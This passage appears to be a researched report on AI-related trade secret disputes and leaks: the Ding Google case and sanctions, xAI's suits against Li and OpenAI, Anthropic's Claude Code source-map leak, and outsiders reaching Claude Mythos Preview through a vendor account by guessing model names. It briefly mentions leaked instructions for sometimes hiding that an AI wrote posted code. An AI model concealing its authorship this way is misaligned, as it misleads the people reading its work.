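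US prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, because the constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. They can in this case because the jury had already returned a guilty verdict, which an appeals court could reinstate without a second trial. The court will read the evidence in the government's favour and ask whether any rational juror could have found the required intent. If so, Ding will face a new sentence. If Ding wins his own appeal, he could get an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts. The espionage counts would then be very unlikely to stand, since economic espionage also requires the theft of a trade secret.

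### Whether anyone used the files

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them to his personal account. His attempts to raise money in April 2023 suggest that he was not using them. Sinovation Ventures turned him and Yuan down partly because their proposal did not explain the technical implementation in enough depth, even though Ding's account already contained detailed descriptions of how Google had solved similar problems.

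Two pieces of evidence suggest otherwise. Ding uploaded his MiraclePlus video on 19 August 2023 and made it viewable to anyone with the link. It explained technology that prosecutors said Google had built, and a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. If the prosecutors were right, Ding disclosed something about Google's systems to an outsider, although a video for a start-up application probably contained much less than the documents did. The December 2023 download also shows that he still wanted the files shortly before he planned to move to China. The FBI seized his devices the day before the flight, so nobody can know what he would have done with the files there.

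Ding got more use out of Google's name. He told investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, citing his experience at Google as proof. An engineer can usually cite previous work this way without taking any documents. The claims were also exaggerated. The Wire China describes him as a mid-level engineer, while the fundraising material from his time with Yuan said he had led the design of Google's accelerator system.

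This evidence comes from devices and accounts that investigators could search. It cannot rule out that Ding told colleagues in China what he remembered, because such a conversation would leave little trace.

### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, gives the legal basis as the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect on 5 January 2023.

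The Act targets foreign people and companies that have knowingly engaged in, benefited from or significantly supported significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed to a serious threat to US security or the economy, or be likely to do so. A company on the list faces at least five measures from a set that includes frozen assets, limits on bank loans and exclusion from US government contracts. The government can impose these measures without a trial or conviction, so it can penalise companies in China that American courts cannot try.

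The State Department said that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged secrets by the end of July 2022, before the law existed. He stopped uploading to his first account in early May 2023 and did not incorporate Zhisuan until October, though prosecutors say he had founded it by May. The department's case against the company therefore seems to depend on the later uploads, on the copy that Ding made in December 2023 when he was its chief executive, or on the broad word "benefited".

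MiraclePlus is a much more important sanctions target than Zhisuan. Its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive who joined the American start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018 to set up a Chinese branch and continued independently when Y Combinator left China a year later. MiraclePlus has backed companies including SiliconFlow, which provides computing services for running AI models, and the robot maker AgiBot. Both are considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions on an early investor could complicate their dealings with American banks and shareholders.

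The State Department said that MiraclePlus had provided Zhisuan's first capital in return for a share of the company. On 20 October MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said that the US government had not contacted it beforehand and that it was talking to "relevant parties" about getting the sanctions lifted. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for investment. The programme's standard terms were $300,000 for a share of that size. The denial could still be accurate if the money was never paid, which is possible because Google discovered the theft less than six weeks after Ding signed.

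What MiraclePlus knew is less clear. Ding boasted about his work at Google in his application, and MiraclePlus repeated the boast in a biography it published, so it could have asked whether the technology was his to sell. But according to prosecutors, Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google, with a false reference and a product that was not his. The trial was about Ding's intentions, and the programme was not a defendant.

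China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the day after the announcement. It said the sanctions seriously harmed the legitimate interests of Chinese companies, called on the United States to withdraw them, and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It also said China's achievements in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. One prosecution is too narrow to test that claim, but the evidence against Ding did not show that Google's documents had reached another Chinese AI developer.

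## Engineers who change employers: xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

The government prosecuted Linwei Ding, so Google only had to hand over its evidence. When an engineer leaves for a competitor, the old employer more often has to sue and prove the case itself. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. In September it sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, handled both suits. She put temporary restrictions on Li, and in June 2026 she dismissed the suit against OpenAI for good.

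### xAI's account of Li's departure

Li joined xAI in February 2024, when the company had about 20 engineers. He completed a doctorate in computer science at Stanford the same year. He helped develop and train Grok, and his job gave him access to every part of xAI's technology. The account of his departure in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) consists of allegations.

In June and July 2025 xAI arranged for buyers to purchase about $7 million of Li's shares, and he received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on 19 August.

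On 1 August, his last day, Li signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all. xAI says it relied on this certificate and did not investigate him further. Ten days later, it found the upload during a routine review of records from its security software. Detection had taken 17 days, compared with 19 months at Google. xAI described the software as designed to prevent such transfers as well as detect them, but it evidently did not stop this one.

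The company demanded the files back the same day. On 14 and 15 August, Li and his criminal defence lawyer met xAI's lawyers. According to xAI, he admitted in conversation and in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and covered his tracks. On 18 August he authorised a search of his devices and accounts. The company says he had changed the password for the account holding the files on the day of its demand and did not provide the new one. It says he also did not mention several other accounts. His lawyer replied that he did not remember them. xAI sued on 28 August.

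A handwritten admission would be strong evidence that Li copied files, but it would not prove that the files contained trade secrets. In the complaint, xAI described them loosely as "cutting-edge AI technologies" that could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. By the first hearing, Li was accused of taking the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

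Besides trade secret theft, xAI accused Li of breach of contract, fraud over the certificate, and violating a California law against taking computer data without permission. To show that it had protected its secrets, it listed background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and the confidentiality agreement that every employee signs.

### The restraining order against Li

On 2 September 2025 Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which preserves the current situation until a fuller hearing. Li's lawyer had already conceded that the judge would issue one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices, online accounts and passwords within three business days, for up to 14 days. He also had to list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information.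 The order covered only devices and accounts that he had created or used since joining the company, and it let him buy new ones as long as he moved nothing onto them.

Two other terms barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. This gave xAI some control over when he could start working for a rival. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, according to *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026), an analysis by a trade secret lawyer not involved in the case.

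At the hearing, Li's lawyer was mostly concerned about the criminal investigation Li was also facing. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime. Handing over passwords or answering xAI's questions under oath might provide such evidence. Lin gave Li one day to identify the terms he would refuse to obey for this reason, and asked both sides for written arguments. She thought the terms that only forbade him from doing things did not raise a Fifth Amendment problem.

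The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless Lin or the parties extended it. She found that xAI had enough evidence for temporary relief, which requires a good prospect of winning and a risk of serious harm, but not proof of the whole case. The order therefore did not establish that Li stole trade secrets, and six months later Tishler still described the copying as alleged.

### The suit against OpenAI

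On 24 September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get xAI's secrets. It claimed that OpenAI had singled out Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they had access to xAI's code, and had enticed them with generous pay to steal it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported the filing.

OpenAI responded on 2 October with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a case at the start because the plaintiff's factual claims, even if all true, would not amount to a legal wrong. The *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) addresses the allegations one at a time.

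| What xAI alleged | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| On 13 July, Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation that contained confidential information | The presentation never took place, and xAI had not identified any secret in it or anyone who saw it |
| An OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to a "cloud storage location" the day before he uploaded xAI's source code | The link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and Li uploaded the code to his own account |
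| Fraiture copied source code and other confidential material while working at xAI | By xAI's own account, he deleted the code before he started at OpenAI |
| OpenAI used calls from its recruiter and large pay packages to induce both men to steal | These are ordinary parts of recruitment |
| A senior finance executive and other former staff had known confidential information | Having had access to a secret does not show that someone took or used it |

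xAI made some of its most important claims "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe to be true but cannot yet support with direct knowledge. These included its claims about what Li had presented and where the link led, so the company had no direct evidence of a transfer to OpenAI.

Musk helped found OpenAI, left, and later sued it over its change from a non-profit research group to a business. OpenAI described the trade secret suit as another part of his campaign against it, and said xAI was trying to frighten employees who wanted to leave. xAI's claims could be valid even if OpenAI is right about its motives.

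### What xAI had to show

An owner who sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act has to prove that it has a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, or disclosing or using it without consent. Showing that an engineer stole something is therefore not enough to win a suit against the engineer's new employer.

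The former employer can try to prove that the new one itself received or used the material, or induced the theft by encouraging or directing it. It can also claim vicarious liability, under which a company answers for what its employees do as part of their work. An engineer who builds a former employer's secret code into a new employer's product could make the new employer liable this way.

OpenAI could not be vicariously liable for Li, who never became its employee. Fraiture did, but xAI had not alleged any use of its secrets after he started there. Tishler points out that xAI had weakened its own position with the restraining order, which protected the files by keeping Li out of OpenAI but left xAI unable to argue that OpenAI had benefited from them through his work.

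At this stage xAI had to allege, but not prove, facts that made its claims plausible rather than possible. The US Supreme Court set this standard in two cases in 2007 and 2009. A plaintiff that meets it can move on to discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

### Two dismissals

On 30 January 2026, before the hearing, Lin told both sides that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). She did so on 24 February, by which time xAI had revised its complaint once. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

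xAI had pointed out that several employees left around the same time, communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through the encrypted app Signal, and downloaded files while negotiating their new jobs. Lin did not think these facts supported inferring that OpenAI had encouraged theft. As Tishler explains, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, built them into its systems or made a job conditional on them.

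The pattern is suspicious, but it has other explanations. A recruiter who wants several people from one company will naturally contact them around the same time. A departing engineer may copy files without anyone at the new company asking him to. To rule out these explanations, xAI needed something like a message in which the recruiter asked for code.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file a better complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused the request on 9 March on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

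On 15 June Lin dismissed the amended suit too, this time without permission to amend it again. Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026) reported that the ruling centred on OpenAI's recruitment of Li. Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

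Otherwise almost any job interview could expose a company to a lawsuit, since interviewers routinely ask engineers what they have built. This reasoning would not protect an interviewer who asked for specific details knowing they were secret.

Lin did not decide whether Li took anything, whether the disputed presentation happened, or whether any xAI code reached OpenAI, because a judge does not resolve factual disputes on a motion to dismiss. She dismissed the case "with prejudice", so xAI cannot bring the same claims again, and only an appeals court could revive them.

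### The difficulty of proving use

Even a plaintiff with a stronger complaint might struggle to show that a rival had used its secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by Tishler on the website of her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, compares AI cases with older ones in which outsiders could see signs of such use. If a salesperson takes a customer list, the new employer starts calling those customers. In a 2015 software case brought by Autodesk, the judge let the claims proceed because the defendant's program allegedly contained the same bugs and quirks as Autodesk's.

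The most useful precedent for AI companies is a 2019 case about self-driving cars. The developer WeRide sued its former chief executive, its former head of hardware and the company AllRide, alleging that they had used its source code. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code before discovery, so its expert argued that AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after the head of hardware left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted a radar unit at the front centre of its car's roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

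Such an argument is much harder to make about language models. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so a sudden improvement is not strong evidence of theft. Several companies may also discover the same training method independently, or read about it in the same paper.

Tishler also argues that even the developers do not fully understand how their models work, citing remarks by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. This explains less than she suggests, because people can read a model's training code even when they struggle to explain why the model gives a particular answer. A company's repositories usually record who added which lines and when, and staff messages may show where an idea came from. If OpenAI had used xAI's files, an investigator with access to these records would have had a fair chance of finding out. xAI's main obstacle was that it could not get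 access without first making a plausible case.

Courts have not relaxed this requirement for AI companies. A lower standard would help an employer whose files a competitor had used. It would also let a company demand a rival's internal documents based on little more than a few resignations, and xAI and OpenAI are direct rivals. Judges can limit who sees such documents, but searching for them would still be expensive and disruptive.

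### Skill, secrets and the ban on non-competes

Information generally known in a field cannot be a trade secret. An engineer's general skill, including experience, judgement and familiarity with common tools and published research, belongs to the engineer. Someone who learned at xAI how to diagnose an unstable training run can use that ability at OpenAI, but the exact mixture of data and settings that xAI found through months of experiments could be a trade secret.

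Whether information is a trade secret depends little on whether it is in a file or in someone's head. An engineer who memorises a secret recipe does not come to own it, and a copied file of public code contains no secret. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. An engineer who advises new colleagues against a method because it failed at the old company may be drawing on an expensive secret, but the advice may also be the kind of judgement for which people hire experienced engineers.

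Some American states deal with this uncertainty through the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. A former employer can argue that someone in a sufficiently similar new job is bound to use its secrets, and a judge can restrict the person's work without evidence that they have disclosed any. California rejects the doctrine. A state appeals court reasoned in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) that it would turn a promise of confidentiality into a ban on working for competitors. Another held in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

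These decisions follow from California's rule on non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. The state has refused to enforce these agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as for people who sell a business. In other states, a developer might be able to keep a researcher from joining a rival for a year without accusing anyone of theft. In California, where xAI and OpenAI both have offices, engineers can usually move to a rival as soon as they resign.

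The federal statute similarly lets a judge restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. Lin's order fits this rule because she tied the restrictions on Li's work to the files he allegedly held. Once xAI confirmed that the files were gone, he would have been free to work anywhere with everything he had learned.

OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI's complaint amounted to an inevitable disclosure claim. That description best fits the allegations against the finance executive and the other employees, whom xAI accused of little more than knowing confidential information and changing jobs. It fits the allegations against Li and Fraiture less well, because xAI accused both of copying files.

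Without non-competes, Californian developers depend on confidentiality agreements, paid leave before departure, monitoring of file transfers and, when these fail, lawsuits. A lawsuit can have some of the effect of a non-compete even if it never reaches trial. Li lost his new job within weeks because of a provisional order. If he did what xAI alleges, he had little reason to complain. But an engineer who had taken nothing could also lose an offer if the new employer wanted to avoid a dispute, and other staff who saw this might decide not to leave.

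A lawsuit also puts the new employer on notice. Once xAI had publicly accused Li, OpenAI could hardly have claimed ignorance if he had later brought in xAI's files. It could have been liable for using them even if its recruiter had known nothing about the copying. Withdrawing the offer removed that risk, whether or not OpenAI believed the accusation.

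## Anthropic in spring 2026: published source code and unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

xAI could not show that any competitor had received its code. Anthropic's code became available to all its competitors in one morning, because on 31 March 2026 the company published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, by mistake. Three weeks later it confirmed that it was investigating a report that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had offered only to selected organisations. There is no sign that anyone copied model weights in either incident.

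### How a debugging file revealed the code

Claude Code is a program that software developers install on their own computers. It sends their requests to Anthropic's models and carries out the steps the models choose, such as editing a file or running a test. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages.

Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source code private but has to give customers a version they can run. The engineers write the program in the programming language TypeScript. Before a release, a tool called a bundler converts the code into JavaScript, merges many files into one, removes the comments and shortens the names, so a function called "askBeforeDeleting" might become "a7". Computers run the result just as well, but people can barely follow it.

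Bundling also makes errors hard to trace, since an error message gives only a position in the merged file. Engineers solve this with a source map, a second file that matches positions in the bundle to lines in the original files. A source map lists those files and often contains their complete text, so anyone who has it can reverse most of the bundling.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with its 59.8 MB source map, according to VentureBeat (2026). Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March and linked to an archive of the code. The post had more than 30 million views by the next day, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

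Accounts differ on how the map led to the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that it pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Shou using the map as a key to decode the files. Both accounts could be right, because at 40 characters per line the 512,000 lines of code would take up about 20 MB, and the map was large enough to hold that. If the archive was also open to anyone with its address, that was a second mistake, which leaving the map out of the package would have hidden but not fixed.

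Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that the release process had a few manual steps and that his team had done one incorrectly. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, according to the Fortune report *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed the safeguards, but if so, they were too weak to stop a 60 MB debugging file.

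It was the second such mistake. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in February 2025, and NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reported that the company had fixed the problem before it recurred. After the second leak, Cherny said the team had already improved the automation and planned further changes.

### What the files contained

Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", in a statement quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The company said the release had included "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials. The package did not contain Claude's weights and was far too small to hold them.

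TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code* noted that CNBC called the leak partial, while The Register said it contained the tool's entire source. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Claude Code's entire source would still be only part of Anthropic's internal code.

The most valuable part was the harness, the software around the model that lists its tools, gives it instructions and limits what it may do. A language model only produces text, so the harness turns that text into actions, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. It also selects which files, instructions and earlier messages to include in each request, which affects the quality of the model's work. Outsiders had already worked out parts of this by studying the published program, but only the leak made clear how Claude Code puts a request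 together, according to Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, on the intellectual property blog IPKat.

The code also contained dozens of switches for unreleased features that seemed finished. One feature let Claude review its last session and carry lessons into later conversations. Another, called Kairos, kept the assistant working in the background while the user was idle. Developers also found a system that recorded when users swore or expressed frustration, which Cherny described as one way of telling whether people were having a good experience. Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, mentions instructions for sometimes hiding that an AI had written a piece of posted code.

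Axios concluded that competitors had received a free engineering education and a detailed list of Anthropic's plans. The engineering knowledge is probably worth more than the list. Cherny said that most of the company's experiments never reach customers and that it was undecided about Kairos, so a rival that copied every hidden feature might build several that Anthropic later dropped. The harness design, by contrast, had already proved successful in Claude Code, which by February 2026 was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

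The leak also created a security risk for users. The security company Tanium warned that attackers would study how the program handled files on a user's computer and how it enforced its limits. This knowledge makes flaws easier to find, but Anthropic can fix them and release a new version. None of these reports described an attack that used the leaked code.

### Copies and takedown notices

Anthropic removed the package from npm within hours, but users had already put the code on GitHub. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reported an early count of 1,900 forks. Later figures are harder to compare because they measure different things.

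| Moment | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, within hours of Shou's post | 1,900 | Forks on GitHub |
| When Anthropic withdrew the package | Over 41,000 | Forks, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| 1 April | About 8,100 | Repositories that GitHub disabled after Anthropic's complaint |
| Within hours of that complaint | 97 | Repositories still covered after Anthropic narrowed it |
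| By 30 April | 100,000 | Users who had bookmarked Claw-Code, a rewrite in another language |

WeAreDevelopers (2026) repeats the Journal's figure of 41,000, which nobody seems to have reconciled with GitHub's 8,100. The larger count may include several unconnected copies of the code, or forks of a repository that began as a copy and later became something else. Forking a repository takes one click, and the number of forks does not measure how many people read the code or kept it on their own machines.

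GitHub took 8,100 repositories offline, which PiunikaWeb (2026) describes as one leaked copy, nirholas/claude-code, and its entire network of forks. Several reports, including the headline on Jenkins's article, instead describe 8,100 takedown notices. This is implausible, since Jenkins herself reports that GitHub handled only 2,661 notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories.

Most of the repositories that GitHub disabled should have stayed up. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) set out a policy of disabling forks only when a takedown notice explicitly includes them, so Anthropic's notice presumably covered the whole network. That network included forks of the Claude Code repository that Anthropic had published for anyone to copy. A developer known as Theo lost a fork that contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed to Anthropic's public files.

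Cherny said this was unintentional. Anthropic cut its request to one repository and 96 forks, just over 1 per cent of the original total, and GitHub could restore the rest. OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* therefore greatly overstates how many copies Anthropic found when it repeats the Journal's claim that GitHub had removed more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the code.

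Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown abusive and illegal. His objection to the result was fair, but it is harder to show that the takedown was illegal. US copyright law makes the sender of a takedown notice liable for knowingly making a false claim of infringement, and a company that withdraws an excessive claim within hours can plausibly say it made a mistake. The owners of the restored repositories still lost access for a time. As with the 403 repositories in Meta's notice over LLaMA, no court was involved.

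### The rewrite in Python

Anthropic's notices also did not cover the most popular version of the leaked design. Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, saw the takedowns begin and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rebuild the core of Claude Code in Python. According to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, he published the result as Claw-Code before sunrise. Jenkins describes it as the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. xAI gave Jin credit for using its Grok models, which he said greatly helped with the rewrite.

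Jenkins reports that Claw-Code's page later described the repository as "now centred on" the Python version instead of the exposed TypeScript. This wording suggests the repository once held the leaked code itself, so some of its 100,000 bookmarks may come from people who wanted that code.

The legality of the rewrite is unsettled. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the methods it uses. Companies reproducing a rival's program have therefore sometimes used two teams, one to study the original and describe its functions, and another to write new code without seeing the original. An AI tool that reads the leaked files and produces a Python version does both jobs, which looks more like translation, and only the copyright owner has the right to translate a work. Claw-Code's makers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it, but Jenkins points out that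 the claim is legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

Anthropic would also have a problem in court, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code, and US copyright law does not protect work that an AI produced without a human author. Anthropic could answer that its engineers directed and edited the work, using Claude as a tool, but suing Jin would risk a ruling on how much of the program the company owns. Claw-Code was still online on 30 April.

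Trade secret law offers another possible claim, because the federal statute can cover a person who uses a secret knowing that they got it by accident or mistake. The statute is much harder to apply after the owner has put the material on a public registry and millions of people have seen a link to it. A court would also have to consider whether Anthropic, which had made the same mistake a year earlier, was taking reasonable measures to protect its code.

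### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's existence was already fairly widely known because in late March the company had left close to 3,000 files, including a draft blog post about the model, on a publicly accessible system. Anthropic considered Mythos unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a small group that included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

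A few people outside the programme began using the model the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The Next Web reported that the users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use some of Anthropic's models for that job, but the group still had to find Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, its members guessed the model's online location from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. They knew these formats from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give AI developers feedback on their models.

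Mercor had itself been breached through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programmers use to connect to AI models. An attack on the tool let a hacking group called Lapsus$ into Mercor, where it allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The security of Mythos therefore depended on at least two companies besides Anthropic, and on software that neither the contractor nor Anthropic had written.

Knowing the naming formats would have been of little use on its own, because a service can refuse a user who has a model's address but no permission to use that model. The reports do not explain why this did not happen. One possible explanation is that the contractor's environment let any valid account use any model it could reach. In that case, a guessable name was almost the only thing preventing the contractor's staff from using Mythos.

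### What they did, and what Anthropic found

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used Mythos regularly after 7 April. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it still had access at the time of the demonstration, up to two weeks after first gaining it. Anthropic has not said when the access ended.

The source told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work and had asked for simple things, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. This is plausible, because the group had good reason to be careful if it wanted to keep its access. But the source has an interest in making the episode look harmless, and screenshots and a demonstration show only what the group chose to share. Anthropic is better placed to check, since the provider of a hosted model can keep records of the requests it receives.

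On 22 April Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that environment or compromised its own systems. The wording implies that Anthropic learned of the intruders from the report, though it may have had suspicions that it did not mention. It does not appear to have published the results of the investigation, so most of what is publicly known still comes from Bloomberg's account and a brief confirmation.

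Raluca Saceanu, head of the cybersecurity company SmartTech, thought the incident was most likely a misuse of access and not a classic hack, according to BBC comments relayed in The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*. Her description fits the contractor's employee, who misused access that came with the job. The other members had no such permission and got in with the employee's help.

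### Why contractors are a way in

AI developers rely on outside companies to recruit people who write and rate answers, to test models and to supply computing power. Some of this work has to happen before a model is released. CBS News reports that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to develop its models, but even a single vendor can have many workers, and the vendor usually hires them and manages their accounts.

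A contractor's employee can do what an insider can but is subject to fewer controls. Google could question Linwei Ding, lock his laptop and search years of his activity because he worked on its network. Anthropic may have no such control over a vendor's worker, and may not know the person's name. Mistral had a similar difficulty when a customer's employee leaked its model, although that employee had received the model file itself.

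The developer can ask vendors for better security, give each person a separate login and restrict new models to named people. None of these measures requires the developer to trust the vendor's staff as much as its own. Restricting which accounts could reach Mythos would probably have stopped the Discord group on the first day. Monitoring for suspicious requests would not have, since a request to build a website looks like normal use. The limits also have to apply to the developer's own staff. When Anthropic later registered for a stock market listing, it warned investors that people might take jobs there under false identities or be pressured to hand over sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

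### The difference from stolen weights

Both incidents embarrassed Anthropic, but it kept more control afterwards than Meta or Mistral had over their leaked models.

| | Claude Code's source | Use of Mythos Preview | A copied weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders have | The text of a program | Answers from a running model | The model |
| What they still need from the developer | A model to connect it to, or one from another company | A working account | Nothing |
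| What the developer can do | Rewrite the program and repair its flaws | Close the account and add checks | Ask websites to remove copies |
| What outsiders keep | Design ideas and their own rewrites | The answers they saved | A working model |

Each new release of Claude Code makes the leaked version more outdated, but competitors still know its design. Claw-Code and similar projects can also use that design with other companies' models, so the leak may help people who never use Claude.

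A user who had asked Mythos to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have the answer after the account was closed. Fortune (2026) argued that the incident pointed to a wider danger for defenders, because AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than people can repair them. Even two weeks of access could therefore matter a great deal if the user were less cautious than the Discord group. But that user would have had to ask Mythos to find each flaw before losing access, and could not have asked about software released later.

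Someone with a copy of the weights would face no such limit. Anthropic could not cut off their access or change the copy, which would keep every ability it had when it was stolen.

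## How fast leaked material spreads, and whether it can be recalled

Thousands of people copied Claude Code's source within a day, while the documents that Linwei Ding took from Google were in his personal account for 19 months before the company found them. In the table, "escape" is the point when a copy left the places where its owner allowed it or, for Mythos Preview, when unauthorised use began. The first interval begins when the person responsible, or the approved group they probably belonged to, could first open the material. "Wide copying" means that many people unconnected with the leaker had the material.

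| Case | First access to escape | Escape to wide copying | Escape to detection | Escape to public disclosure | Result of removal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion weights, 2022 | At most 16 days | Unknown | Unknown | Same day | No attempt known; official release 5 days later |
| NovelAI weights and code, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Notices to GitHub and Google; copies stayed in circulation |
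| LLaMA weights, 2023 | At most a week | Under 3 days | Under 3 days | Same day | Meta closed the link and had 403 repositories disabled; the torrent survived |
| SDXL 0.9 weights, 2023 | About 2 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No attempt known |
| miqu weights, 2024 | Under 4 months | Within days | At most about 3 days | Same day | No attempt; the files stayed up |
| Llama 3.1 weights, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same day | No attempt known; official release next day |
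| Claude Code source, 2026 | None; the release itself gave access | Hours | About a day at most | About a day at most | Package withdrawn and 97 repositories disabled; rewrites stayed online |
| OpenAI research discussions, 2023 | Unknown | None known | Unknown | At least 14 months | Unknown |
| Google chip and data-centre documents, from 2022 | 3 years | None known | 19 months | 21 months | FBI seized Ding's devices and searched his cloud account |
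| xAI files, 2025 (alleged) | 17 months | None known | 17 days | 34 days | Court ordered Li to surrender devices and accounts; outcome unknown |
| Use of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Same day | No file escaped | About 2 weeks | 2 weeks | End of access unconfirmed |

Some of these intervals are upper limits. Meta closed the leaker's link on 5 March 2023 but may have known of the leak earlier. *Inside Claude Code* dates the faulty release of Claude Code to 30 March, and Chaofan Shou announced his discovery early the next morning.

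### Copying times

The time a transfer takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

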